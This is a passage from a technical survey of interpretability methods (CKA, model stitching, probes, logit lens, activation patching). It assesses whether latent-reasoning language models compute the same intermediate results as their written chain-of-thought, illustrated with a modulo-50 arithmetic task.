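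The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. With the two largest models included, the similarity scores were 0.901 for the failed problems and 0.839 for the solved ones. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems spread each model's attention more evenly over the text, which averages away the differences between models. In six models, attention was more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48 for individual models, but these correlations don't establish the cause.

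Sampling bias doesn't easily explain the difference. For unrelated states of width 4,096, the bias formula gives 0.953 for the 201 hard problems and 0.948 for the 224 easy ones. That gap is far smaller than the observed 0.067, although the bias would also change if hard problems had a different effective dimension. Usama and Chang subtracted the mean from the activations, which they present as a partial safeguard, but this leaves the biased diagonal in place. Their nearest-neighbor check is more convincing. The overlap between a problem's five nearest neighbors in the two models was 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones.

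The mix of problems in each group could also affect the gap. Models easily distinguish math problems from sentence completions, so a group that mixes benchmarks more evenly could score higher for that reason alone. Within single benchmarks, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense. But these scores are noisier and more biased, because splitting the two groups by benchmark leaves only about 50 problems in each part on average.

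On GSM8K the pattern reversed. Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic allows few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge forming this explanation after seeing the result. But the two routes to 29 show that even short calculations can have different intermediate results. The models had also not yet written anything, so the successful ones may just have represented the problem more consistently.

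The drop in similarity from 0.875 to 0.274 may reflect differences in how models begin a reply, although it looks like stronger evidence that they reason differently. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly, but that layer is not necessarily where the model decides anything. At the end of the prompt, the final layers prepare the first output token, and models may start their replies differently even when they would go on to take the same steps. The study also gives a score of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless most of the layers after the split are at the very end.

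The untrained networks matter most for interpreting other CKA scores. They scored 0.864 against each other, well above the trained pairs, and their nearest neighbors also matched more often. Neighbor matching doesn't depend on the diagonal, so sampling bias can't explain all of this similarity. Much of it must come from the questions and the architecture the networks share. A score of 0.85 between a latent reasoner and its explicit counterpart, measured at the end of the prompt, would therefore be unremarkable, especially if they started from the same pretrained weights.

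The position where hidden states are measured also limits what such a score can show. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) measured how closely hidden states matched a reference set of representations as models generated text. Averaging over generated tokens eventually gave a closer match than any single token, while averaging over prompt tokens did not improve the match. Some of the relevant structure seems to build up as the model writes, after the point where Usama and Chang took their measurements.

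Usama and Chang also asked whether models use the information they share. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from the hidden states changed 1.5% of answers, and 5.5% in a larger test on problems that most of the models had solved.

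They conclude that shared information about correctness has little causal effect. That may be true, but a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right is different from the values that produce the answer. A model could compute 13 and then 29 without using any such prediction, so removing the signal would not change the calculation. The small effect is therefore little evidence about whether the models share intermediate results or use them.

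### One model with different prompts

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, come closer to comparing hidden and written reasoning, because they test one model in several modes. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B GSM8K problems in an "implicit" mode, an "explicit" mode with the instruction to think step by step, and a "concise" mode with examples of short solutions. Accuracy was 58.5% in the implicit mode and 68.5% in the explicit mode.

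For each run, Sahoo and colleagues averaged the lengths of the hidden-state vectors over all positions at each of the model's 28 layers. This gave a profile $T$ of 28 positive numbers. They compared two profiles by the cosine of the angle between them, and did not use CKA or RSA. About 20% of problems scored at least 0.7, and the average was 0.43. Sahoo and colleagues infer that the other 80% or so involve different computational strategies. They attribute the 20% figure to the comparison with explicit reasoning in one passage and to the comparison with concise reasoning in another.

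Such a profile can't identify an algorithm, because it records each vector's length but not its direction. If a network arranges the 50 values of $s_2$ in a circle around zero, the vectors for 13 and 24 have the same length. Runs that compute different intermediate results could then have identical profiles. Profiles can also differ when the computation is nearly the same, since most current transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it.

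The reported cosines are also difficult to reconcile with the formula. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the standard deviation of each profile divided by its mean, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two profiles across layers. Then

$$\cos(T_1, T_2) = \frac{1 + \rho\, c_1 c_2}{\sqrt{(1 + c_1^2)(1 + c_2^2)}}$$

Sahoo and colleagues report "depth" scores from which $c_1$ and $c_2$ can be estimated. Each score is the sum of three terms: the share of layers above the median length, the share with especially large changes in length, and a function of $c$. The definitions fix the first share at one half and the second at one quarter, so only $c$ can vary. The reported depths of 0.513 for implicit and 0.523 for explicit reasoning imply $c$ values of about 1.08 and 1.18.

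With those values, perfectly correlated profiles have a cosine of almost exactly 1, and uncorrelated profiles have a cosine of 0.44. An average of 0.43 would therefore mean that a layer's vector length in one mode is unrelated to its vector length in the other. But Sahoo and colleagues also report that vectors are short through layer 18 and then grow rapidly. If both modes follow that pattern, the cosine between their profiles should be close to 1.

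The reported range extends down to 0, which is even stranger, because the cosine of all-positive profiles can only approach 0 if each run has long vectors only at layers where the other run's vectors have almost no length. The figures may come from a different calculation, such as one that subtracts each profile's mean first, which would make the cosine equal to $\rho$.

Both modes show exactly seven "reasoning hops", which Sahoo and colleagues also treat as a sign of similarity. The count would be seven whatever the model was doing, because they define a hop as a layer where the change in length is in the top quarter, and the top quarter of 27 changes contains seven. Other numbers in the study conflict with each other. For example, there are 44 confident but incorrect answers in the main text but none in a table in the appendix.

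The implicit mode probably also included written reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues define it as standard generation, and they describe no step that stopped the model from writing out its work, which a model trained to solve math problems normally does. The comparison may therefore be between two styles of written reasoning. Even a run without text would not directly measure the hidden computation that accompanies written reasoning. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, a study of models that control vehicles and robots, that removing the written reasoning can alter a model's computation in several ways.

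### Similar geometry, different function

Changing how a model reasons can have little effect on its CKA score. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen et al., 2026) compared base models with versions trained to reason better by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Linear CKA showed that this training largely preserved the overall geometry, while a nearest-neighbor measure showed that local neighborhoods had changed. Supervised fine-tuning distorted the overall geometry as well as local neighborhoods. Coconut and CODI rely on supervised training, so some of the difference between a latent reasoner and its original model may come from fine-tuning in general. Comparison with a text model fine-tuned on the same solutions would help separate that effect from the effect of reasoning in vectors.

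Similar features may also fail to substitute for each other. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a preprint from August 2026, examined how models represent the same problem in different languages. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a small number of active features, here 128. An added training term encouraged the autoencoder to use the same features for a problem in both languages. This raised the CKA similarity between the languages, but the preprint reports that this was not enough to make the features functionally interchangeable.

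The researchers tested whether features were interchangeable between languages by patching features from one language into a run in another. Features from the same problem disrupted the model less than features from a different problem in 86% of comparisons, and less than random values in 93%. So the shared features carry information about the particular problem. But comparing the disruption with that from the wrong problem's features is a weak test, because a patch can pass it and still damage the model's output.

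## Model stitching: feeding one process's states into the other

Model stitching tests whether two networks' hidden states are similar by substituting one network's states for the other's. An investigator runs the first part of one network, passes its hidden state through a simple trained map, and feeds the result into the last part of the other network. If the combined network still performs the task well, the second network can use the first one's states, whether or not the two sets of states look alike.

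Let $f$ be the sender and $g$ the receiver. If $f_{\le i}$ stands for the sender's layers up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $j$, the stitched network is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big), \qquad T(v) = Mv + b$$

A map $T$ of this form, a matrix $M$ plus a constant shift $b$, is called affine. Training adjusts only $M$ and $b$, while both networks stay frozen. The score is the stitched network's accuracy compared with the receiver's own.

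*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method with image classifiers. The receiver, AlexNet, had an error rate of 43% on its own. Replacing its early layers with another classifier's, without a map, raised the error rate above 99%. With a trained map, layers from a classifier trained on the same photographs as AlexNet gave 43% error when the stitch came after the first convolutional layer and 50% after the fifth. Layers from a classifier trained to recognize places did as well at the first layer but gave 65% error at the fifth.

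### Usable states instead of similar ones

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that stitching has several advantages over CKA. If we add 1,000 random coordinates to a hidden state, CKA falls, but a stitch can discard them. Stitching also measures differences as lost accuracy, and a three-point loss is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. Finally, stitching can show that one network's states work in another even if the reverse fails.

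In their experiments, image classifiers trained from different random seeds could be stitched together at every layer with little loss of accuracy. They also compared an ordinary classifier with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but stitching never lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points.

The four-problem example from the discussion of CKA shows why stitching and CKA can disagree. The explicit run stored $(s, 3t)$, the swapped run stored $(3s, t)$, and the $t$-only run stored $3t$. Suppose the explicit run's later layers output the product $st$. Dividing the swapped run's first coordinate by 3 and tripling its second reproduces the explicit run's states exactly, so the stitched network is always right. The $t$-only run has the same state for two problems with opposite products, so a network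 stitched from it gets at most half the problems right. CKA gave the opposite ranking, with 0.22 for the swapped run and 0.99 for the $t$-only run.

The two measures are still related. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, limits how much error a stitch can add, provided that the receiver's later layers don't respond too sharply to small changes. The $t$-only run shows that a stitch can still add a lot of error within such a limit. A stitch can also work well when similarity is low. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy, and CKA dropped below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy.

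### Stitching a latent thought into a written run

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a latent thought can replace the first written step for the inputs 3, 4 and 6 in the modulo-50 task. The investigator runs the latent reasoner on the question and saves the latent thought that is supposed to match that step. The investigator then gives a text model the question and the first step, up to the token "13". At that position, the investigator replaces the text model's hidden state at a chosen layer with the mapped latent thought $T(h)$ and lets the model continue. If the model then writes 29, the latent thought may have supplied what the written step would have.

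But the text model could also have found the answer without the latent thought. In the usual experiments with image classifiers, the stitch replaces all the input to the receiver's later layers, but in a language model, a stitch at one position replaces only the state at that position. Later positions can still use attention to read "13" from the layers below the stitch, or read 3 and 4 from the question and multiply them again. The investigator has to block those paths or give the two models different numbers, so that the text model's answer shows which source it used.

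For the reverse test, the investigator saves the text model's hidden state at "13", maps it, and feeds it to the latent reasoner in place of a latent thought. In CODI, the mapped state can enter before or after the small extra network. The text model's state should probably come from a middle layer, because the last layer mainly selects the next token.

Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. For example, a latent thought that holds several branches of a search might contain everything a written step needs, but the state behind the written step follows only one branch, so it could not replace the latent thought.

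A separately trained text model is a better receiver than Coconut's own writing mode. Coconut's staged curriculum trains that mode to use latent thoughts without any map, so a successful stitch into it would mostly show that the training worked.

Insulla and colleagues note that if the receiver's layers after the stitch are linear, the stitched network is only a linear function of the sender's state. Stitching a latent thought in just before the text model's output layer is therefore almost the same as training a linear probe to predict the next token. The receiver adds more than such a probe only if several of its layers come after the stitch.

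As of December 2026, no one appears to have published either test on a latent reasoner. Chang and colleagues came close with their linear map, but they did not feed its predictions into a written run. Most of the evidence on how far to trust stitching comes from image classifiers.

### Training the map on the task or on the states

Researchers train the map in two main ways. Task-loss matching chooses the map that gives the stitched network the best answers, while direct matching chooses the map whose output is closest to the receiver's usual hidden state for the same input:

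$$\text{Task loss:} \quad \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{Direct:} \quad \min_T \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \big\|\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong answer and $y$ is the correct one. Direct matching never uses $y$.

Task-loss matching usually gives higher accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues found that task-loss matching worked almost perfectly at the layers of one type of image classifier, while direct matching failed badly at several of them. Direct matching treats all errors of the same size alike, so it may leave a small error in a direction that the receiver depends on. Task-loss matching also did better when the researchers limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Under that limit, direct matching keeps the directions with the most variance, which aren't always the ones that most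 affect the answer.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that the higher accuracy has a drawback. They stitched layers within a single network, where any reasonable measure should find each layer most similar to itself. They used ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten of a small vision transformer (ViT). They also tested whether each measure could match layers at the same depth in two copies trained from different seeds.

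| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT | Different seeds, ResNet-18 | Different seeds, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct-matching stitching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

With task-loss stitching, a layer often scored as less similar to itself than to some other layer. Balogh and Jelasity had started the training from the direct-matching solution, which does not have this problem, so the task-loss training caused it.

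Their explanation is that task-loss training finds states that produce the right answer but that the receiver never normally encounters. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the network's usual states from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detector completely separated the states from task-loss stitching from the receiver's usual ones. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where leaving the states unchanged would have worked perfectly. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classified its states as normal.

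Direct matching is clearly safer within one network, but its advantage between transformers is small. It picked the right one of the ViT's 12 blocks 11.85% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. CKA picked the right block only 34.81% of the time. Latent reasoners are transformers too, so a stitching score may not reliably identify which layer of a text model matches a given layer of a latent reasoner.

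Errors of this kind could also obscure the order of reasoning steps. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that states from late layers of an image classifier worked well in much earlier layers of another, but rarely the other way round. They proposed two explanations. The late layers may keep enough information about the image, even if only its category, for the map to pass on what the receiver needs. Or the map may "hack" the receiver with unusual states that happen to produce the right output. Their measurements did not show which explanation was right, though later results from Balogh and Jelasity support the second. In a latent reasoner, a late latent thought might likewise stitch into the first written step and seem to match it only because it already contains the answer.

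### Colors and noise that pass for digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be stitched together even when they use completely different information. In one experiment, the receiver recognized handwritten digits in grayscale images with 99.0% accuracy, while the sender had learned to classify plain patches of color into ten classes, one color per class. They trained and tested the map between the networks on color patches, and counted an answer as correct if the receiver named the digit assigned to that color. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried.

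They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to make thousands of artificial "hidden states" around each one. These also stitched fully into a digit classifier. In a similar test with a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, noise scored below 5% at the first two stitching points, but 96.59% at the third and 100% after that. The classifier itself scored 76.13% on real photographs.

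In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map to shift every label by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked well, especially in later layers, so the map had clearly done more than translate between two versions of the same information.

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the sender's states form well-separated clusters. When they increased the noise so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. Linear algebra makes this explanation plausible. If the cluster centers $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ are linearly independent, then for any targets $t_1, \ldots, t_k$ there is a matrix $M$ with

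$$M m_c = t_c \quad \text{for every } c$$

An affine map can send each cluster of the sender's states to any state that makes the receiver give the desired label. The clusters only need to be distinct and compact enough, whatever distinguishes them. This works for up to as many clusters as the sender's states have coordinates, which is far more than ten.

Smith and colleagues deliberately departed from normal practice in these experiments by training the map on a different task from the one the receiver had learned. But they also ran a test closer to normal practice, stitching a color classifier into a digit classifier on images where color and digit always agreed, and again found full compatibility.

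### Taking states before the answer exists

These results suggest that a stitch between reasoning models could succeed even when the models compute the answer differently. The modulo-50 task has 50 possible answers, and hidden states typically have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. If a latent thought already encodes the answer, its states can form 50 clusters, and an affine map can send each cluster to a state from which the text model writes the corresponding answer. The stitch would then succeed whether the latent reasoner had found 29 through 13, through 24 and 7, or through some other shortcut.

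A more informative stitch uses a latent thought from before the answer is available. A probe can help find one by checking whether the answer can already be read from each latent thought. But a probe can miss an answer in an unfamiliar format. A latent reasoner that sees the whole question at once may also compute the answer very early.

Giving the two models different numbers is a stronger safeguard. Suppose the latent reasoner receives 5, 4 and 6, so that $s_2$ is 21, while the text model receives 3, 4 and 7. If the stitch transfers only $s_2$, the text model should combine 21 with its own last input, 7. The three possible sources of information then lead to different answers:

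| What the text model uses | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ from the latent thought | 21 × 7 + 1 = 148 | 48 |
| Its own question or written step | 13 × 7 + 1 = 92 | 42 |
| The latent reasoner's final answer | 21 × 6 + 1 = 127 | 27 |

Here a latent thought that contained only the final answer could not reliably lead to 48. Since 46 × 6 + 1 = 277 also leaves a remainder of 27, the text model could not determine whether $s_2$ had been 21 or 46.

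Even an answer of 48 would not prove that the latent reasoner had computed 21. The latent thought might hold only the inputs 5 and 4, and the text model's later layers could then do the multiplication. As a control, the investigator can stitch in the latent reasoner's hidden state from the end of the question. If that works as well, the latent thought may have added nothing. Stitching into a later layer also helps because it leaves the text model fewer layers in which to multiply.

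The map could also memorize the answers, because a hidden state with 4,096 numbers is large enough for the map to send each of the 2,500 pairs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to its own target. Testing the map on new pairs guards against this.

Longer problems need a separate test for each intermediate result. With four inputs, a latent thought that successfully supplies $s_3$ does not show whether the model formed $s_2$ first, because the model could have reached $s_3$ by another route.

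### When a stitch fails

A failed stitch is ambiguous because training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues trained maps from 50 random starting points and 50 direct-matching solutions. The random starts sometimes got stuck at poor maps, while the direct-matching starts did consistently well. The researchers describe a stitched network's accuracy as only a lower bound on what is possible.

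Some of the failures in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* may have the same cause. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have made noise work in the early layers of the ImageNet classifier, since they trained each map for only 20 epochs and did not tune the settings. The sender's own ability also matters. Their ordinary ImageNet classifier stitched well into one trained on images with misleading textures, but the best stitch in the reverse direction scored 49.17%, against 76.13% for the ordinary classifier alone. They attribute the lower score mainly to the sender's poor performance on its own task. A less accurate latent reasoner could fail to stitch into a text model for the same reason, even if it attempted the same steps.

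Both models may also have the intermediate result without any affine map between their representations of it. If one network places the 50 values of $s_2$ along a line and the other places them around a circle, no affine map can turn the line into the circle. A more flexible map could, but it might do some of the missing computation itself. The investigator may also have chosen the wrong latent thought or layer.

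Balogh and Jelasity give more weight to a failed stitch. They consider failure under task-loss matching suitable evidence that two networks are not functionally similar, presumably because this method succeeds so easily even when the networks have little in common. That inference is reasonable if the investigator has started training from a direct-matching solution, tried several layers and positions, and shown that the same procedure works between two text models that differ only in their random seed. Without those checks, a failed stitch is weak evidence about the latent reasoner.

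### Stricter versions of the test

Direct matching prevents some false successes by training the map to produce states close to those the receiver normally produces. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that it can still produce false successes. They trained one image classifier on pictures in which added colored pixels revealed the category, then stitched it into an ordinary classifier. Every training method they tried, including direct matching, gave high similarity scores in the later layers of ResNet-18.

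One of those methods was their own. Functional latent alignment requires the stitched network to resemble the receiver at the stitch and at each later layer up to the one before the output. If the receiver has $k$ layers, the map minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l \, \frac{\big\| g_{[j+1:l]}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g_{\le l}(x) \big\|}{\big\| g_{\le l}(x) \big\|}\right]$$

where $g_{[j+1:l]}$ stands for the receiver's layers from $j+1$ to $l$, and applies no layers when $l = j$. The weights $C_l$ are equal by default. The method is less strict than direct matching about small errors at the stitch that later layers remove, and stricter than task-loss matching about how the receiver reaches its output. It still failed to expose the classifier that relied on colored pixels.

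Athanasiadis and colleagues solved most of this problem by changing the inputs used to train the map. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's hidden state almost matches its state for the real image. The receiver may still respond to the two images very differently. The team then trains the map on these artificial images, with the receiver's responses to them as targets, and tests it on ordinary images. If the sender detects only colored pixels, an artificial image need not contain anything like the original object. A receiver that recognizes objects then gives responses that don't fit the real category, and the map learns nothing useful.

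With this invariance-aware version, similarity between the two classifiers quickly fell to chance, while classifiers that differed only in their random seed remained much more similar. It also largely stopped maps from using colored pixels that appeared in neither network's own training data. No training target worked best in every case, and for one larger transformer, matching the receiver's output failed even when the sender and receiver were the same network.

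The method has been tried only on image classifiers, and text can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. The modulo-50 task offers a substitute because some inputs, such as the pairs (3, 4), (4, 3) and (2, 6), share the same $s_2$. If the latent thought is nearly identical for all three, its replacement in the text model should lead to the same next step each time. But the latent thought may also encode the original inputs, in which case it would differ across these pairs.

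### Tying the map to interventions

Ordinary stitching can use information that the sending model does not use. Suppose a latent reasoner stores 13 but computes 29 from 24 and 7. A stitch could pass the unused 13 to a text model, which would then write the correct next step.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, addresses this by exchanging only part of the hidden state and requiring the exchange to work in both directions. The method learns a rotation for each network, with a scale factor, that gathers the information relevant to behavior into a few coordinates. To transfer that information from network $A$ to network $B$, it computes

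$$h_B' = Q_B^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the scaled rotations, and $D$ selects the coordinates to exchange. The rest of $B$'s state does not change. Training includes transfers in both directions between $A$ and $B$, as well as transfers between different inputs within each network. The reported score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

The transfers within each network help exclude unused information. If changing the stored 13 doesn't affect the latent reasoner's own answer, transferring that value within the latent reasoner won't produce the predicted change, which counts against including it. The method combines stitching with activation patching, which replaces hidden states within one model.

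Grant compared the two methods on small recurrent networks that read a series of symbols and then produced the same number of responses. Ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map, whereas Model Alignment Search needed at least four dimensions. According to Grant, stitching can use fewer dimensions because it overwrites the receiver's entire state, so it needs to supply only one workable state for each behavior and doesn't have to reproduce the normal variation in the receiver's states.

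CKA and RSA suggested that the hidden states of the recurrent networks and small transformers were fairly similar, but Model Alignment Search gave a low score. Earlier work had found that the transformers recount the symbols at every step, whereas the recurrent networks carry a running count in their hidden state. A text model and a latent reasoner could differ in a similar way, because the text model can look back at a written "13" while the latent reasoner has to keep the value in its vectors. A low score at one position could therefore mean that the two models keep the same intermediate result in different places.

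Grant also applied the method to versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model fine-tuned to produce toxic or nontoxic text. Information exchange was more successful between toxic versions than between toxic and nontoxic ones, so the method can at least run on a language model of that size. The method doesn't guarantee that the exchanged coordinates are free of irrelevant activity, and most of the tests used very simple tasks.

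The result also depends on what the investigator requires the exchange to transfer. In its most general form, Model Alignment Search requires only that the receiver behave as the sender would have, so a latent thought that already contains the answer could still pass. The method can also target a single variable, using training labels based on how the output should change when only that variable changes. For arithmetic, Grant defines separate variables for the running total and the number of operations left. In the modulo-50 task, the investigator would exchange $s_2$ alone and require the answer to change from 42 to 48, as in the example above.

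## Checking whether the hidden process forms and uses the intermediate results

RSA, CKA and stitching compare two models with each other. An investigator can instead take an intermediate result from the written solution, such as the 13 on the way to 29, and look for it inside the latent reasoner. Probes and the logit lens can show whether a hidden state contains 13 in a readable form. Patching can test whether the model uses the 13. The investigator changes the hidden state and checks whether the answer changes in the way expected from the written solution.

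### Probes and the logit lens

To train a probe, an investigator runs the model on many problems, records the hidden state at one layer and position, and labels each state with the value of interest. A simple classifier learns to predict the labels, and the investigator tests it on new problems. For CODI on the modulo-50 task, Liang and Pan used the linear classifier

$$f(h) = Wh$$

where the hidden state $h$ has 256 numbers and $W$ has one row for each value from 0 to 49. The prediction is the value whose row gives the highest score, and random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They trained a separate probe for every combination of layer, position and value, which came to 896 probes for problems with seven inputs.

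A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the model never computed the intermediate result. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control for this. The investigator trains a second probe on random labels that it can learn only by memorizing, and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's. The gap tends to be large for linear probes, while more flexible probes often do well on both sets of labels. On the modulo-50 task, the control labels could be random numbers, one assigned to each pair of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

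Even a perfect probe can't show whether a model has computed 13 or only 12. We get the same 50 groups whether we group the problems by $x_1 x_2$ or by $x_1 x_2 + 1$, so we can turn a probe for one value into a probe for the other by relabeling its rows.

The logit lens avoids this ambiguity, and it needs no training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, presents it as a way to see which tokens a model favors partway through its layers. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state:

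$$\tilde{p}^{(l)}_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\, \text{LN}(h^{(l)}_t)\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}_t$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output layer's weight matrix, and LN is the rescaling the model normally applies just before the output layer. If the result gives the token "13" a high probability, the state encodes 13 in the same form the model uses to write it.

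The logit lens works only if earlier layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. They often do, because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, but they don't have to. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, for example, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while a version with a trained translation for each layer did. A state that the logit lens can't read may therefore still contain the value.

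### Why a readable value may be unused

Models often store information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

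Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for the same type of network fell to about 60%. But in artificial tasks, networks also encoded properties that varied randomly with respect to the task. Latent reasoners seem especially prone to encoding information they don't use. CODI's student shares weights with a teacher that writes "13", so it might represent 13 because of those shared weights without using it to compute the answer.

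Results from real latent reasoners suggest the concern is justified. Chang and colleagues applied the output layer to averaged latent thoughts, and the top token matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time. But in their transplant experiment, described earlier, replacing the latent thoughts rarely changed the answer.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether readable intermediate results are specific to latent reasoning. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 models on GSM8K and counted how often the decoded tokens matched an intermediate result in the written solution. Their control model without the feedback loop produced more matches overall than CODI, even though it was less accurate (26.4% against 41.8%).

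*Scratchpad Thinking* reported that even-numbered steps in CODI's latent thoughts stored numbers and odd-numbered steps performed the operations. Aswal and colleagues found similar alternation in several other models, including one that had trained only on written solutions and received the extra positions at test time. The alternation disappeared when they trained CODI from Llama-3.2-1B. In every model, the match between each latent thought and the written step at the same position became much worse at later steps.

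These findings show that the readable pattern alone is weak evidence for a hidden scratchpad. They don't explain the other evidence in *Scratchpad Thinking*, where disrupting numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps.

### Patching and a prediction made in advance

Activation patching begins with two runs. The clean run receives the original problem and answers correctly, while the corrupted run receives a problem with one input changed and answers incorrectly. The investigator copies a hidden state from the clean run into the same place in the corrupted run and lets the model continue. If the correct answer returns, that state carried information that affects the answer. Over many problems, the recovery is

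$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after patching} - \text{accuracy when corrupted}}{\text{accuracy when clean} - \text{accuracy when corrupted}}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the patch completely repaired the damage, and 0 means that it made no difference.

An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the investigator predicts a particular new answer. Suppose the model receives 3, 4 and 6, for which the intermediate result $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 29. The investigator replaces its hidden state with the one from a run on 5, 2 and 6, where $s_2$ is 5 × 2 + 1 = 11. If the model uses $s_2$, it must now compute 11 × 6 + 1 = 67 and answer 17. Merely disrupting the model would rarely produce 17, since there are 50 possible answers.

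But the run on 5, 2 and 6 also has 17 as its own answer, so a patched state that already contained the final answer would pass the test too. As with stitching, a different last input for the donor, here 7, separates the two explanations:

| What the patched state supplies | Answer with donor 5, 2, 6 | Answer with donor 5, 2, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 29 | 29 |
| The intermediate result, 11 | 17 | 17 |
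| The donor's final answer | 17 | 28 |
| The closed form's values, $x_2 x_3$ and $x_3 + 1$ | 3 × 12 + 7 = 43 | 3 × 14 + 8 = 50, which leaves 0 |

The last row describes a model that uses the closed-form route and combines the donor's values with its own first input, 3. With the second donor, each of the four explanations predicts a different answer. A state that supplied 5 and 2 separately could still lead to 17 if later layers multiplied them, so it helps to combine the patch with a linear probe.

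Patching can also mislead by putting a network into a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network stores values on a circle of radius $r$, with one value at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Copying only the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center.

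Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common intervention methods. A shift is harmless to most claims if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and those pathways may happen to produce the predicted answer. Copying a complete hidden state from a real run avoids impossible states at that position, but its combination with the states at other positions may still be unusual.

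This may partly explain a contrast in Chang and colleagues' results. Nudging an early latent thought in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers, far more than transplanting real latent thoughts did. The nudge shows that the model can respond to a latent thought, but the transplant better indicates how much it normally depends on one.

### Two updates: CODI uses the written result

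The strongest evidence that a latent reasoner follows the written steps comes from the simplest version of the modulo-50 task. Liang and Pan trained CODI with a small three-layer transformer and six latent thoughts. They call a problem with two updates, such as 3, 4 and 6, a two-hop problem.

The intermediate result $s_2$ was readable at all six latent thoughts. The logit lens gave the correct value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the latent thought, and linear probes were right almost every time. The probes could already recover $s_2$ after the second layer at the start-of-thought token, which comes just before the first latent thought. So in this model, the latent thoughts seem to carry the result forward after the ordinary layers have computed it.

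Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input by doubling it and patched in clean states one position at a time. Patching the start-of-thought token after the second layer restored accuracy completely. Recovery was around 80% at the first latent thought and 70% at the second in earlier layers, but patching later latent thoughts did not restore any accuracy.

The model handled the last input, $x_3$, differently. When Liang and Pan corrupted it, patching the latent thoughts never helped, but patching the position just before the answer restored accuracy completely. Probes also found $x_3$ at that position but not in the latent thoughts. The model apparently copies $x_3$ directly from the question and combines it with $s_2$ at the end. This is not a shortcut, because the written solution also needs $x_3$ only for its last calculation.

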